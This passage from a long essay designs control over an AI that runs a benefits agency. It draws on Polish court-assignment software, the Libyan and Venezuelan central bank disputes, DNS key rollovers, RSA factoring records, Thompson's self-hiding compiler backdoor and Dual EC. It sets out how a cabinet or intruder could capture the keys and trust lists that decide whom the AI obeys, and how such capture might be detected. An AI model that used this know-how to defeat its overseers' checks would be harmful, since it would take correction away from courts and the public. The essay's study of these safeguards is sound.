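- A case could go into the draw again if someone had since deactivated its category. Mazur wrote that this happened only occasionally and had a negligible effect. In a court with 20 judges, somebody who could repeat a draw ten times would raise the chance of getting a chosen judge from 5% to 40%.
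- A certain sequence of steps could reduce a panel of three judges to one. The contractor discovered this in testing, and the ministry knew of no court where it had happened.
- After an update, the program left absent judges out when it shared a judge's existing cases among colleagues, contrary to the rules. The ministry warned every court within three days but took about a month to repair it.

Mazur called none of these critical, but acknowledged that serious errors in the program's first year had significantly affected assignments. The ministry had also commissioned a security audit, including a source code review, due to finish on 10 January 2026. The letter documents mistakes rather than rigging, but it also shows that a single update from the ministry can change how cases are assigned in courts across the country.

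### Changing the rules around the draw

In autumn 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, changed the regulation so that the program would draw only the lead judge of a three-judge panel. Court heads, whom the ministry selects, would choose the other two (Brussels Signal, *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases*, 2025). In Brussels Signal's *In Tusk’s Poland, justice isn’t blind* (2025), the official who had overseen the program's launch under the previous government wrote that court heads could now hand-pick panels for political cases. Żurek replied that drawing all three judges had left them running between hearings and delayed cases, and that court heads would follow clear rules that a body of judges at each court had reviewed (300Polityka, 2025).

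That November, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal unanimously ruled against the change. It held in *The Minister of Justice's Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules of* (2025) that a regulation cannot replace a draw that a statute requires, and found that the minister had substantially altered parts of the text after consulting the National Council of the Judiciary. According to Newsday (2025), the EU's Court of Justice then ruled that the Tribunal was not independent because the previous government had politicised its appointments. The Tribunal's reading of the statute may well be right, but its composition gave opponents a reason to disregard the ruling.

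Żurek could change which decisions the software made without tampering with it. A cabinet could do the same at the benefits agency by editing the table of who may give which orders.

A Warsaw court also raised the secrecy of the code with the EU court, asking whether a panel was lawful when a judge joined it through a ministry-built program whose source code outsiders could not inspect. Its questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025), included an allegation that a body within the Warsaw court had arbitrarily taken the cases from the previous judge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* observes that a fair draw for the new judge can hide the unfair removal of the previous one, because the result looks like chance.

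In March 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Spielmann, proposed accepting random draws with safeguards against arbitrary use and interference, but prohibiting the removal of cases from a judge under rules that require neither criteria nor reasons. In its judgment of 15 October, the court accepted a panel chosen by a draw after the previous judge had been released at their own request, even though that judge could not challenge the reassignment. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the court also indicated that the program should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

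Spielmann thought a judge needs no separate right to appeal a reassignment if the parties, or the court itself, can have it reviewed within the case. That reasoning doesn't apply to signing keys. After a reassignment, the case continues before another judge, but if the benefits agency's verifier rejects every key the courts hold, no court can make it obey a ruling that the rejection was unlawful.

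### One root or three at the benefits agency

Suppose that just before an election, the cabinet orders the benefits agency to pay a one-off bonus on Friday to claimants in districts the cabinet hopes to win. On Monday a judge finds the bonus unlawful and signs an order to stop it, and the cabinet objects.

The cabinet can properly appeal to a higher court or ask the legislature to change the law. In the meantime, the verifier has two genuine but contradictory orders, and the table must specify which one prevails. If the latest order prevails, the cabinet can sign its own order again on Tuesday and the bonus goes out. The table should therefore let only a higher court lift the judge's order. Whether that rule holds depends on who controls the roots and the trusted list.

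If the executive controls the only root, the cabinet can block a court order. As a party to the case, it knows when to expect the judgment. On Sunday its appointee revokes the certificates of both of the courts' issuers, citing a security incident, and on Monday the verifier rejects the judge's order. If the cabinet acts too late to do this, the appointee can certify a new issuer in the courts' name. That issuer then certifies a false appeal judge, who lifts the order. The public log and the three-day wait might expose the false judge, but a court that noticed would need a valid key to object. If the legislature voted to cancel the bonus, the cabinet could block it in the same way.

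Suppose each branch has its own root, but an administrator whom the cabinet can dismiss keeps the list of trusted roots. The cabinet can no longer use its own root to revoke a judge's key or impersonate a judge. However, the administrator can still delete the courts' root from the list, or add one of the cabinet's keys and label it as the courts'. If the courts' root is deleted, the verifier will reject anything signed under it, even though the judges still hold the root key securely.

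In the third design, the verifier rejects any change to the trusted list or the table unless the right bodies have signed it. Signatures from any two of the three branches are not enough in a parliamentary system, because the cabinet usually controls a majority in the legislature and the two could together remove the courts from the list. The required signatures must therefore include the courts' own and the audit office's. The verifier then accepts the judge's order on Monday, and the cabinet has to appeal.

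| Design | Can the cabinet block the judge? | Can it invent an appeal judge? | What if the courts lose their root key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One executive root | Yes, by revoking the courts' issuers | Yes, by certifying a false issuer | The courts have none to lose |
| Three roots, list run by the agency | Yes, by deleting the courts' anchor | Yes, by adding an anchor | The administrator installs a new one |
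| Three roots, jointly signed list | Not through the list | Not through the list | The courts can't sign their part of the change |

The last cell shows the drawback of the third design. The courts could also refuse to replace an issuer that intruders had captured. Dividing the courts' root key among judges from several courts, with a threshold signature, makes losing it less likely. The agency also needs a slower way to replace that key, perhaps with the consent of the audit office and two-thirds of the legislature after several weeks' public notice. A simple majority would be too weak a check because the cabinet usually controls one.

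The third design also needs a change to the rule for missing revocation data. Under that rule, a verifier that has gone three days without a recent list holds any order to stop a payment. A cabinet could therefore delay the judge's order until the bonus had gone out by blocking the lists from the previous Thursday on. When the verifier holds an order to stop a new payment, the agency should hold the payment too. Nobody depends on the bonus yet, and the agency can still pay it later if the cabinet wins.

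The cabinet could also tell the treasury to pay the bonus by hand. The third design can't prevent this, but officials who made the payment would be disobeying a published court order, and some might refuse.

A less visible route is to choose who hears the appeal. If the justice ministry runs the program that assigns cases, it may be able to steer the appeal to a sympathetic judge, who lifts the order with a genuine key. The verifier could demand a signed record of the draw, but the ministry could then block any judge by withholding the record. The courts should therefore run the draw themselves, in a way that outsiders can repeat:

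1. The court publishes a numbered list of the eligible judges and the digest of a secret random number.
2. It waits for a number that nobody can predict or control, such as the result of that evening's national lottery.
3. It reveals the secret number, combines it with the lottery result and computes the digest of the two. The remainder after dividing this digest by the number of judges picks one from the list.

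Anyone can check the secret against the published digest and repeat the calculation, so the court can't quietly draw again. But whoever decides which judges are eligible could still leave out everyone except the cabinet's favourites. The Polish program has the same limit, since Mazur wrote that court staff would always have to enter some of its settings. The court should publish a reason for each judge it leaves off the list, early enough for the parties to object before the draw.

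## Passing root keys on when governments change or are disputed

The benefits agency's cabinet will one day lose an election, and the next cabinet will need a key that the verifier accepts. If the outgoing ministers cooperate, they can use their key to sign the new one. If they refuse, or if two groups both claim to be the cabinet, somebody else has to decide which key the verifier should accept.

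### How an old key introduces a new one

In a routine handover, the holder of the old key signs the new public key, much as the old root keys in The Update Framework approve their replacements. The verifier then accepts both keys until the holder revokes the old one.

The domain name system has replaced its root key this way twice. The computers that look up names for users, called resolvers, store the public half of the key. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that a resolver that updates itself must keep receiving the new key, signed by the old one, for at least 30 days before trusting it. The wait gives the real owner time to notice if a thief has used the old key to sign a successor.

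The dates of the first change come from Wessels, in *KSK Rollover Post-Analysis*, and most of those for the second from slides published by nog.fi, a network operators' group:

| Step | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| New key generated | October 2016 | 2024 |
| New key published, signed by the old one | July 2017 | January 2025 |
| New key takes over | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
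| Old key revoked | January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |

The first change happened a year late because ICANN postponed it two weeks before the planned date, after early data suggested that many resolvers had not picked up the new key. When it went ahead, ICANN heard of only two internet providers with outages, according to APNIC Labs, and could not establish the cause. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) also reports that users had no major problems. Some resolvers started behaving oddly three months after the change, apparently because the revoked key was still in the published set, according to Wessels in *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

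The pandemic delayed the second key change. ICANN then abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the hardware module was reaching the end of its life. The 2024 key took over on schedule, and ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no sign of widespread disruption. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, adds that ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was assessing them.

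A device can miss a key change because it was switched off while both keys were valid, or because its automatic updates failed without anyone noticing. It then rejects everything signed with the new key. A device may also keep trusting the old key, which is more dangerous because anyone who gets hold of that key can sign forgeries that the device will accept. In March 2025, about 0.5% of the resolvers that reported their settings still trusted the 2010 key, six years after its revocation. APNIC suggests that old copies of the key in operating system updates may be the cause.

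Nobody could reliably measure readiness before the second key change. By March 2025, up to 90% of reporting resolvers trusted the new key, but that figure ignored how many people used each resolver. In April 2026, APNIC tested users instead, and fewer than 20% of those whose resolvers check signatures appeared ready. The test relied on an error message that prompts a computer to ask another resolver, which muddled the results, and APNIC itself found them improbable. The change went smoothly that October, which suggests that the test was mostly wrong.

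The benefits agency has one main verifier, so its staff can read the list of trust anchors directly. Its standby system is more likely to be left with an outdated root, since it may be unplugged when the root changes. The agency should keep every signed handover in order, so that a machine that has missed three changes can work through them one at a time. Staff should also compare the final key with a digest published elsewhere, because someone who obtained a retired key could forge a chain of handovers from that key onward.

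### Keys that weaken with age

An attacker may be able to calculate a retired key instead of stealing it. The DNS root key uses RSA, a method in which each public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product can calculate the private key. For example, if the primes are 61 and 53, the public key could consist of their product, 3,233, and the number 17. The private key would then be 2,753, because 17 × 2,753 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1), or 3,120. With real keys, the product is so large that finding the primes is impractical.

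Factoring larger RSA numbers became practical in September 2026. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. Eric Lu of Cognition factored one of 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to run on graphics chips. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports Weis's view that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of such chips.

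A standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number n is:

e^(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. The DNS root key has 2,048 bits, so these records do not threaten it. But a verifier that still accepts a 1,024-bit root from an earlier government is in trouble. It doesn't help that the old ministers divided the private key among seven holders, or destroyed it, because the attacker works from the public half.

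Root keys are especially exposed to ageing because they are awkward to replace. ICANN nominally aims to replace its root key every five years, but each of the first two stayed in service for about eight. APNIC points out that such long lifetimes mean the root will need protection against quantum computers sooner. ICANN has also consulted on changing the root's signature method, and its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports that the 12 responses ranged from broad support to technical concerns. The agency should give every root key an end date and, on that date, remove the key from all its verifiers, including the standby.

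### Libya's missing passwords

Sadiq al-Kabir had run Libya's central bank since 2011. The bank receives the country's oil revenue and pays state salaries in both halves of the divided country. On 18 August 2024 the Tripoli-based Presidential Council announced decrees to replace him. The bank rejected them as legally void and suspended operations, according to a United Nations (2024) report to the Security Council. According to DW, the bank said it stopped work because someone had abducted its head of IT, and that it would "not resume operations" until his release.

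On 25 August the Council's committee forced its way into the headquarters. It found that the staff had left and key operations had shut down, according to Libya Security Monitor's *PC-appointed board takes over CBL HQ amid condemnations* (2024). Kabir had gone abroad, and in a televised briefing the new deputy governor pleaded with him to "give the people the passwords", quoted in Bloomberg's *Libya’s Central Bank Coup Turns to Farce With Plea for Passwords* (2024).

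The new board needed the codes to make transfers, and in the meantime it asked commercial banks to pay state salaries from their own reserves. Kabir still controlled the central bank's website and used it to tell the commercial banks to ignore anyone "impersonating" board members. The new board was meanwhile issuing statements on the central bank's verified Facebook page, Reuters' *Libya central bank showdown risks spiralling into wider crisis* (2024) reports.

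The passwords delayed the new board for less than three weeks. By 12 September Kabir conceded that employees had returned and that his rivals controlled domestic payments, including salaries. But he said that more than 30 foreign institutions had stopped dealing with the bank, so it could not access its money abroad. The board denied this, according to The New Arab's *Libya still cut off from foreign banks, ousted central banker says* (2024). The United Nations later supported Kabir's account, finding that international banks had largely halted transactions with Libya.

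An earlier dispute also casts doubt on the importance of codes. In 2014 the parliament in eastern Libya, which foreign governments recognised, appointed a rival governor. New Lines Magazine's *How Libya’s Central Bank Chief Survived a Decade of Conflict* stresses that Kabir kept the bank's SWIFT codes, but those codes only identify a bank. Sending payment instructions requires separate credentials. The article also reports that Western governments refused to recognise the rival's appointment, which probably mattered more.

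Eastern factions had shut down oil production in protest at Kabir's removal, at an estimated cost of $1.4 billion. On 26 September 2024, in talks run by the UN mission, delegates from two rival legislative chambers agreed on Naji Issa as the new governor, instead of Kabir or the Council's nominee. Issa took office on 1 October.

People who held the building and won back the staff could restart the machines, but they couldn't make foreign banks accept their authority. The benefits agency's verifier could be like the machines or like the banks. If its administrators can install a trust anchor, any group that takes over the office will soon have a working key. If the verifier requires signatures from outside the agency, the group won't have a working key until those signatories accept it.

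### Two boards for 31 tonnes of gold

Venezuela's central bank has 31 tonnes of gold, worth about $4 billion, at the Bank of England. In 2018 the Bank declined a request to withdraw part of it, citing money-laundering rules, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). In early 2019 Britain recognised Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, as Venezuela's president in place of Nicolás Maduro. Guaidó appointed a board for the central bank, while Maduro's board kept running it in Caracas. Both boards claimed the right to give orders about the gold.

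City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* recounts how the case went back and forth through the English courts until the Supreme Court ruled against Maduro's side in December 2021. The court held that judges must accept the British government's statement of whom it recognises as head of state. Maduro's control of the ministries, the army and the central bank's offices made no difference to who was president in an English court. The Supreme Court left open whether to give effect to Venezuelan judgments that had annulled Guaidó's appointments, and lower courts later declined to do so. Guaidó's interim presidency ended in January 2023, but the rulings in favour of the board he appointed still stand.

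American law gives a similar choice to one official. Under a 1941 amendment to the Federal Reserve Act, control of a foreign state's account works as follows:

1. The state's accredited representative tells the Secretary of State who may control the account. The Secretary decides which representative to recognise.
2. The Secretary accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the Federal Reserve bank holding the money.
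3. If the bank then pays on that person's order, the law conclusively presumes that it acted lawfully, and nobody else can claim the money from it.

In January 2019, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified Juan Guaidó's authority over certain Venezuelan accounts. In effect, the Secretary acts as a certificate authority for foreign governments. A bank holding those accounts can rely on the certification instead of working out who governs Venezuela, just as a verifier relies on a certificate instead of investigating whether the signer is a judge.

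In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro, and Delcy Rodríguez, a senior figure in his government, became interim president. Two days after the capture, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper suggested to Parliament that the gold was unlikely to move because Britain did not recognise the new administration, according to Fox News' *World leaders criticize US capture of Nicolas Maduro*. By April, however, Britain's ally the United States had recognised the administration, as Phenomenal World's *Producing Scarcity* (2026) reports.

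In August, Rodríguez's side and representatives of Venezuela's opposition-led National Assembly elected in 2015 agreed to recover the gold together and spend it on reconstruction after the June earthquakes. A member of the opposition delegation said that the money would pass through US Treasury accounts and that international firms would audit the spending.

The agreement hasn't released the gold. In October Rodríguez told Britain "Enough with the excuses", according to the Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026), and Caracas raised the matter again when a British minister visited in December. *UK Leaves Venezuela Gold Fight to Courts* (Martinez, 2026) reports that Britain replied that it could not intervene and referred both camps to the courts. But the courts follow the government on who is head of state, so someone in Rodríguez's position can be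 sent back and forth between the two for a long time.

### When the old holder refuses to sign

A signature can transfer authority from one government to the next only if the old key holder agrees to sign. If the holder refuses, an outside body has to choose who gets that authority, as the UN-backed talks did in Libya and the British government did over the gold. A designer can write that body's public key into the verifier in advance, but the body then becomes part of the root of trust.

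Suppose the agency's cabinet loses an election, alleges fraud and refuses to sign its successor's key. The agency could have prepared for this in several ways:

| Design | What it does after the refusal | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring mandate | Ends the old cabinet's power to give orders | Anyone who can postpone the election or change the verifier's clock |
| Certification by the electoral commission | Gives the declared winner a key | A commission that declares a false winner, or none |
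| Certification by the highest court | Gives a key to whoever the judges find lawful | Judges loyal to one side |
| Caretaker mode | Keeps existing payments going without either cabinet | Whoever gains from delay |
| Recovery keys | Let outsiders install a new key | The outsiders, or whoever can put pressure on them |

An expiring mandate is the simplest to build. The cabinet's certificate could end 60 days after the last lawful date for an election, so nobody would have to confront the ministers to take it away. The verifier needs the correct date, and an administrator who set its clock back a year would make the old cabinet's key valid again. To prevent this, the verifier should reject any date earlier than the latest signed entry it has read from the public log. A war or a flood might justify postponing the vote, so the country needs some way to extend a mandate. The courts and two-thirds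 of the legislature could approve a 90-day extension, although a cabinet with enough allies in both could keep renewing it.

After the old cabinet's keys expire, somebody must still certify the winner before the new cabinet can take over. If the verifier requires certificates from any two of the commission, the court and the legislature, one captured certifier can't install a false cabinet or block the real one. A cabinet that expects to lose might replace the commissioners and several judges shortly before the vote. To guard against this, the verifier could accept only certifiers' keys registered at least a year earlier, with named substitutes in case someone dies. A cabinet could still get around that rule by replacing the certifiers more than a year ahead. Coalitions also collapse between elections, so the legislature must be able to start the same procedure after a vote of no confidence.

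If no cabinet gets two certificates by the deadline, or two rival cabinets both do, the verifier should enter caretaker mode. The AI would keep applying the existing benefit rules and obeying the courts, but it would accept no new policy from either cabinet. This would also make the agency less useful as leverage, because claimants would be paid automatically and neither side could stop the payments. In Libya, each side could hurt the other by stopping bank transfers or oil, and ordinary people waited for their salaries.

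Caretaker mode has to work for much longer than its designers may expect. Libya's crisis lasted about six weeks, but the dispute over Venezuela's gold has gone on for more than seven years. If the AI only repeated the last payment list, as the emergency standby does, more than half of the payments would be wrong after seven years, at the same assumed rate of change. It must therefore process deaths, new claims and changes of address. A formula fixed in advance could raise benefit rates with prices, so that inflation doesn't erode their value.

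A cabinet that expects to lose could exploit the freeze. It could order a generous bonus for its own districts the day before the vote, then dispute the result so that the bonus continues indefinitely. Caretaker mode should use the rules in force when the campaign began and keep later changes only if a court confirms them. The power to declare a dispute also needs limits, because a losing candidate who could trigger the freeze with a complaint could block any new government. A missed deadline or two conflicting sets of certificates would be a better trigger because either is harder to manufacture, though a captured certifier could still help cause one.

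Recovery keys are for when the certifiers themselves have stopped working. Seven holders outside the government, perhaps including retired judges and a university, might be able to install a new root if five agree, after a 30-day public notice that gives people time to object. If the sitting cabinet can block the recovery by objecting, it will, and the keys will be useless against the ministers they exist to remove. If it can't, five private citizens can replace a lawful government's key. Sending objections to the courts is better than either, but if the courts have been captured too, the holders must either be able to proceed without them or give up.

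Choosing foreign holders would protect the keys from domestic police. It would also give other governments a way to influence who runs the benefits agency, and those governments may disagree, as Washington and London did over who represented Venezuela. The best compromise is probably a mixed group in which neither the domestic nor the foreign holders can reach five alone.

The agency may never use its recovery keys, so they are easy to neglect. Their holders retire or die, and the keys become easier to break as computing power grows. If the agency had installed a 1,024-bit recovery key twenty years ago and never replaced it, someone with enough graphics chips could now break it and choose which cabinet the AI obeys.

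## Testing whether some final point of control always remains

The benefits agency's recovery keyholders guard against the certifiers failing, and the certifiers guard against a cabinet refusing to leave. Each safeguard gives somebody else power over the AI, so the keyholders need checking too. Philosophers call this a regress, in which every check depends on a person or machine that needs checking in turn.

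Because a country has a finite number of people and machines, the chain of checks must either end with a party that nobody checks or loop back to one already in the chain. Some trust is unavoidable in both cases, since everyone depends either on the last party or on an attacker not capturing the whole loop at once.

The regress doesn't imply that one party must hold this trust or that nobody could detect its capture, though people often conclude both. A loop of trust has no last party, and people who can't rule out capture in advance may still find evidence of it later. Both points must hold even when the tool people use to inspect a system is corrupt.

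### A compiler that hides its own back door

A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that adds a back door found in nobody's source code. Thompson, who co-wrote the operating system Unix, built it like this:

1. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the login program. Whenever it compiled that program, it added a back door that let him in.
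2. He made the compiler recognise its own source code as well. Whenever somebody used it to compile a new compiler, it inserted both changes.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source code.

After that, anyone who read the source code would find nothing wrong. Compiling a new compiler from the clean source would produce another corrupt one. Thompson took the idea from a US Air Force security study of the 1970s. His moral, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have attacked any program that handles other programs, or even the instructions built into a chip, where a back door would be even harder to find.

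The same trick would work on the benefits agency's verifier. Even if experts had read every line of the published code, a corrupt compiler could detect when it was compiling the verifier and add an extra trust anchor. Independent rebuilds would not reveal the extra anchor if every builder used that compiler.

### Comparing compilers from different makers

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to catch Thompson's compiler by using another one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A came from compiling its own published source code with an earlier copy of itself. The tester also needs a compiler T that other people made:

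1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, A₁, differs from A byte by byte, because T has its own way of writing machine instructions. But A₁ should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A₁. Call the result A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A. If A is honest, both came from the same source code by way of compilers that behave identically, so the two files should match to the last bit.

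If A contains Thompson's back door, A₂ will lack it and the files will differ. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and one he had deliberately corrupted.

T can be slow and can even contain its own back door. It defeats the test only if it recognises A's source code and inserts the same tampering as A. The tester therefore needs T to be independent of A, which is a much weaker requirement than being fully trustworthy.

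Independence also changes the effect of adding more parties. When the verifier accepted any of five certificate issuers, each with a 1% chance of capture, one bad issuer was enough and the risk rose to 4.9%. If the agency instead repeats Wheeler's test with five other compilers, and each has an independent 1% chance of carrying the matching back door, all five must be bad for A to pass. The chance of that is:

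0.01⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

That figure isn't credible, because compilers borrow code from one another and run on the same few makes of chip. But extra comparisons do make an attack harder, since the attacker has to corrupt each one, whereas extra issuers give the attacker more ways in. The tester also doesn't need to know which of the compilers is honest.

A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which compiler is at fault, and the cause may be minor, such as a date embedded in the file. As with reproducible builds, a match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. The method works for the verifier but not yet for the AI's weights. The tester also relies on the program that compares the files, though anyone can repeat the comparison on a different machine.

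### Constants that nobody could explain

Many signature schemes contain another thing that users accept without proof. The US standard for elliptic-curve signatures, called ECDSA, relies on curves of the form:

y² = x³ − 3x + b

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, and everyone who uses a given curve shares the same b. NIST published its curves in 2000 and gave a "seed" for each one. The seed is an arbitrary-looking string of digits, and b comes from a digest of it. This was meant to reassure people, because nobody can choose a convenient b and work backwards to a seed.

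But the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had supplied the seeds without explanation. Suppose it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million. It could have tried a few million seeds, kept one that gave a weak curve, and later worked out the private key of anyone who used that curve. Such a constant would be part of the benefits agency's root of trust even though no list of trust anchors includes it, and dividing the root key among seven holders would not remove the weakness.

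Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who was said to have made the seeds, remembered hashing a joke, perhaps something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People spent years looking for the phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (16 October 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found in under half an hour that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had started from the computer's clock.

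Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by rewriting the procedure and running it. The seed for P-256, one of the NIST curves, is the 1,842nd candidate produced when the generator is set to the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. Anyone can repeat this check without having to trust Anthropic, Valsorda or the NSA.

The discovery also limits how much the NSA could have cheated. Suppose it was free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time. That gives:

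63,072,000 × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰ choices

The most specific technique cryptographers had proposed for planting a weakness needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the new evidence rules it out completely. Planting a weakness that affects one curve in a million would still have been possible, but outsiders would have had to miss it in more than 25 years of study. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why. The factor of 16 allows for this discrepancy.

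Most researchers already trusted the curves, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the practical effect is small. But the question went unanswered for 26 years, though the NSA could have answered it in 2000 with one line of documentation.

Suspicion of another standard proved better founded. Dual EC, which NIST published in 2006, generates the random numbers that computers use to make keys. It has two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number s. At each step it does two things:

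- It outputs most of the digits of the horizontal coordinate of sQ.
- It replaces s with the horizontal coordinate of sP.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a number e and set P = eQ. That person could take an output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, and so recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by e gives:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

This is the generator's next internal number, so whoever knows e could predict everything the generator produced afterwards, including other people's keys. Anyone else would have to compute e from P and Q, which is as hard as breaking the curve.

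Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They showed that the points left room for a back door, but could not show that anyone knew e. Press reports in 2013, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, strengthened the suspicion, and NIST dropped Dual EC from its recommendations in 2014. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states as fact that the NSA inserted a back door. That is very likely, although nobody has published e.

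Outsiders therefore found good evidence of tampering in one case and against it in the other, without the NSA's help. Both findings took years, but an intruder could stop 30,000 payments in minutes. The agency should insist beforehand that every constant in its verifier come with a procedure outsiders can rerun. Taking constants from the digits of π would leave less room for choice, though somebody would still decide which digits to use and how.

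### Where the regress stops in law

Lawyers faced this regress long before programmers did. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced the validity of a county council's by-law to a minister's order, the order's to a statute, and the statute's to the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No higher rule makes that last rule valid. Hart called it a rule of recognition and held that it exists only because judges and other officials in fact use it to decide what counts as law. Asking whether it is valid is like asking whether the metre bar in Paris, then the standard for all other measures, was really a metre long.

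A trust anchor has the same logical position as Hart's rule, since nothing above it authorizes it. But Hart's rule depends on the habits of thousands of people, which can't be stolen or copied, while whoever can change one file controls the verifier's anchor.

Officials' habits can also diverge, as in a South African case that Hart discussed. In 1952 the country's highest court struck down a law that removed Coloured voters from the common electoral roll. Parliament responded by declaring itself a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overrule the judges, and it reversed their decision. The ordinary courts then held that this new body was not a court.

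The government accepted this for the time being, but got its way in 1956 after enlarging both the Senate and the highest court. Official practice therefore only delayed the takeover, by about four years. At the benefits agency, a parliament that controlled the table could have added its new court that same afternoon, and the AI would have obeyed the court from its first order.

### Guards in a circle

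In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took up the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who guards the guards. He imagined three guards and a treasure. The first guard protects the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Every guard is watched, without the need for an infinite supply of guards.

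Hurwicz added an important condition, that watching must actually make people behave. Suppose the treasure is worth V, and a guard who reports a colleague earns a reward R. In a circle of n guards, a thief has to buy the silence of all the others, so stealing pays only if:

V > (n − 1) × R

With three guards, a treasure worth 900 and a reward of 500, the two bribes cost at least 1,000, so the theft loses money. But control of a government is worth far more than most rewards, and somebody outside the circle has to pay those rewards. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials eventually caught them in a sting operation, which also helped the officials' careers.

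Bendor and Swistak (2024), in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, prove that in any finite organisation, either somebody goes unreviewed or the reviews contain a cycle. If everyone has a reviewer, we can go from any member to their reviewer, then to that person's reviewer, and so on without end. Because the organisation has a finite number of members, this chain must eventually return to somebody already in it.

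So there need not be a final point of control, in the sense of a party whom nobody can correct. There is always one in a narrower, physical sense, because at any moment one machine either releases a payment or doesn't, and the person standing beside it can unplug it. The designer can still influence whether anyone else will notice and be able to fix the problem before claimants go hungry.

The agency might draw up its own circle like this:

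| Party | What it could misuse | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Their orders and root key | Higher courts, and the legislature by changing the law |
| Audit office | Its signature on changes to the trusted list | The legislature, by replacing its head |
| Cabinet | Its orders and its power over staff | The courts and the legislature |
| Legislature | Laws and appointments | Voters, and the courts |
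| Voters | Their choice of legislature | The courts, where the constitution protects a minority |
| Developer | The next version of the AI | The agency, by refusing that version |
| Verifier's administrator | The device | The audit office, by inspecting it |

Every party has somebody in the last column, but that isn't enough, because two officials who review only each other also each have a reviewer. Bendor and Swistak call a group an oligarchy if it reviews everybody else, directly or through others, and nobody outside reviews it. They prove that when groups as well as individuals must answer to somebody, a path of reviews has to run from every individual to every other.

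A designer should therefore test combinations too. If a cabinet and a legislative majority act together, voters and the courts can still correct them. But if the cabinet also postpones the election and removes the courts' trust anchor, nobody can correct them, even though the cabinet and the majority each still formally have a reviewer. Requiring the courts' own signature on changes to the trusted list preserves the courts' ability to correct them.

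The theorem, however, does not account for how long each check takes. Voters may get a say only every four or five years, which deters a minister who wants another term but does not help a claimant this month. The circle therefore needs some fast links, such as the judge's right to object to an unfamiliar certificate within three days. The slow links mainly serve to keep the people who operate the fast ones honest.

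Bendor and Swistak also show that some reviewers in such a system must judge specialists whose subject they don't know. Few voters understand certificates, and few legislators could find a flaw in a verifier, so checks that an amateur can carry out are especially valuable. For example, almost anyone can see whether two digests match, even if they can't explain why the digests should match.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with adding reviewers in *The Limits of Organization* (1974). If B reviews every decision that A makes, then B in effect decides, and the original problem now applies to B. Arrow's remedy was to review only occasionally, or only when results are bad enough. If the audit office had to countersign each court order, it would become the authority whose capture mattered most. It does less harm, and probably nearly as much good, if it signs only rule changes and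 inspects a sample of orders afterwards.

### Leaving or copying the system

When somebody captures a blockchain, a shared ledger kept on many computers, its users can also fork it, which means copying the whole ledger, changing the rules and carrying on without the intruder. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network built on a blockchain. The purchase included a large stock of tokens that gave their holder votes on who ran the network. Sun's side took control with the help of cryptocurrency exchanges, which voted with tokens their customers had deposited. Within weeks many users had moved to a copy called Hive, which left out Sun's tokens.

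Sun's capture was real, but what he had captured was suddenly worth much less. The people who made the copy also decided whose tokens to leave out, so they held the same power they had objected to Sun having. Users could check that power by refusing to follow them.

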